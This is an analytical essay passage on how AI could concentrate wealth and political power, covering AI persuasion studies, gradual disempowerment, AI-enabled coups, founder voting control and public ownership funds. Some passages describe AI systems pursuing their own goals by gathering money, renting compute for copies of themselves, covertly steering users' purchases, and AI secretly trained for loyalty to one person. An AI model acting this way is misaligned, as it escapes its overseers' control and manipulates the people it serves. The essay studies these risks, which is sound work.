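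Blocking a law is usually easier than passing one, since a federal law needs the House, the Senate and normally the president. Rights of access to platforms and higher taxes on capital would both need new laws, so people who get rich from AI under the present rules would only have to block them.

### Persuasion that costs almost nothing

AI could make political persuasion much cheaper. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. A campaign can also run as many copies of a chatbot as it can pay for, whereas the supply of good canvassers is limited.

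A chatbot can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 percentage points.

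These results are closer than they look once we account for how many people each approach reaches. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have the open conversation, average opinion would move by about 1 point, the same as eight weeks of covert argument with everybody. Getting even 5% of voters to argue with a chatbot sounds difficult, and many of those who agree probably follow politics closely and made up their minds long ago. The effect might also fade, as the effects of early campaign contact do. Changing someone's view of one economic policy is also easier than changing their vote.

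Cheap persuasion doesn't obviously favour the rich. If a persuasive chatbot costs a few cents per conversation, a poor candidate can afford it too, and a large advertising budget is worth less. But a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users would have an advantage, because it wouldn't need to persuade people to start talking to it. Shifting the vote by even one percentage point could decide a close election. To do this, the company would have to manipulate its own customers for weeks, and its employees or outside testers might notice.

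### When the powerful need fewer people

The wealthy have always had to pay other people to do things for them, and those people can refuse. Three works from 2025 argue, for different reasons, that AI could remove this limit.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't, and governments that keep human officials fall behind their rivals. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies that depend less on people then use their wealth to change laws and culture, which weakens the remaining checks until people can no longer regain their influence.

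The argument assumes that AI can replace people almost everywhere, that anyone who doesn't replace them will lose out to competitors, and that votes and property rights won't protect people who are no longer useful. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work and are among the most powerful voters in rich countries. If AI systems do what their users ask, they could also warn voters about what is happening and help them organise. But pensioners live in states that still need younger people to work and pay taxes, so their success doesn't show what would happen if a state needed nobody's work or taxes.

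Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, but focus on the incentives of powerful people. Some governments that live off oil neglect schools and courts because their income doesn't depend on a productive population. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that live off AI to behave the same way. They propose spreading AI widely, building tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions beforehand.

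This assumes that a few owners collect most of the income from AI, and that the oil comparison holds. Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy. Political scientists also dispute how common the oil problem is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, using data covering many decades, that relying on oil didn't make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it did make them less democratic from about 1980, after governments had taken over the profits from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the money from AI goes to the state, to private owners or to everyone.

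*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route to political power. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and coups have failed because such people disobeyed. AI systems that replaced them might obey whoever is in charge. Someone could also secretly train the systems to be loyal to one person. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

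The danger depends on AI being able to do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and on few people being able to inspect it. Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, and robots would have to improve a lot. Rival companies also tend to catch up within months, which makes sole access harder to keep, although companies keep their newest models internal for a while before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues think developers and governments can lower the risk by training AI to refuse illegal orders, checking it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a soldier who is afraid.

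Wealth is the source of the problem in *The Intelligence Curse*, but in a coup, control over AI systems matters much more than money. A chief executive or head of state could have that control without owning much.

### Control without ownership

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows that founders can have far more voting power than their ownership would give them. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board, Fortune reported. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but would not reduce the 50.1% vote.

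The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The founders' control also ends if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The arrangement is defensible because it stops investors from forcing Anthropic to put profits ahead of safety, but it requires everyone else to trust a few people for a long time.

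It also means that widespread share ownership doesn't spread power. Index funds may give millions of savers a small piece of Anthropic, but those savers together couldn't outvote seven people. Measures of wealth inequality don't capture this. If the founders gave away their shares as promised, the Gini coefficient for wealth would fall slightly, but control of Anthropic would not change.

### AI systems that gather wealth for themselves

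An AI system with goals of its own might also seek money for itself, because money is useful for nearly any goal. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). To keep running, for example, such a system could rent computing power for copies of itself, pay people who didn't know whom they were working for, and hire lawyers. Its bargaining skill would then matter even if its human principal gained nothing from it.

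The law makes it hard for an AI system to hold wealth of its own. An AI system generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, and Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids treating AI as a legal person. Banks have to identify their customers, including the people who own or control a company. An agent that trades through a brokerage account is trading with its principal's money and could keep some for itself only by stealing it.

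These rules have gaps, however. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, which software can hold. In 2024 Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, and its holdings later passed $1 million when fans sent it tokens. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an American company could be left with no human members and follow instructions that software carries out. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and a court would probably look for the person who set it up. The simplest way around all these rules is to have a human agree to act as the owner.

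An AI system could also influence how money is spent without owning any. If people routinely accept their agents' advice on what to buy and where to invest, a system with its own aims could favour sellers or investments that further those aims. This would resemble the steering that a duty of loyalty is meant to prevent, but no company would profit from it, and investigators might not know what to look for.

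Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because a system with something to lose would have more reason to trade with people than to fight them. But among equally good investors, those who save the most get rich fastest, and an AI system could reinvest everything it earns, since it doesn't need to buy food and doesn't die. Anyone who gives AI systems property rights would probably want to tax or limit the systems' holdings from the start.

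### Voters, regulators and a public fund

Public opinion is currently the most obvious counterweight. Two-thirds of voters in the 2026 midterms said AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will fear those voters more than the industry's money. That seems right for issues voters follow, but they are much less likely to follow the details of how a law defines an AI developer, and companies can win a lot in those details.

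Taxes on capital would slow the accumulation of wealth itself, but the same legislators would have to pass them. Competition authorities can often act under existing laws, for example by blocking a merger or forcing a dominant platform to change its terms. This could keep one company from collecting most of the profits from AI, but it would do little about founders who control a company with many rivals, or about a rich person's donations.

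A public fund that owns shares in AI companies would spread the gains without relying on wages. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year for the benefit of all American adults. If the companies issued new shares for this and the public kept them, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years. The American government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, taken in 2025, is a small precedent for public ownership.

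The amounts would be modest at first. A tenth of Anthropic, at its value after the first day of trading, is about $380 per American, which would return $19 a year at 5%. The fund would pay out much more, and people would need it most, if AI companies came to earn a large share of all income.

A fund has two weaknesses. Ordinary shares bring money but not much control, so a public stake in a company like Anthropic would not reduce the founders' voting power. And a government that lived off AI dividends would depend less on its taxpayers, which is how Andersen and Ross think oil came to harm democracy. Paying the money directly to residents would help, because they would notice if it stopped. Alaska has done this with its oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help reduce a budget deficit, and state politicians have argued about its size ever since.
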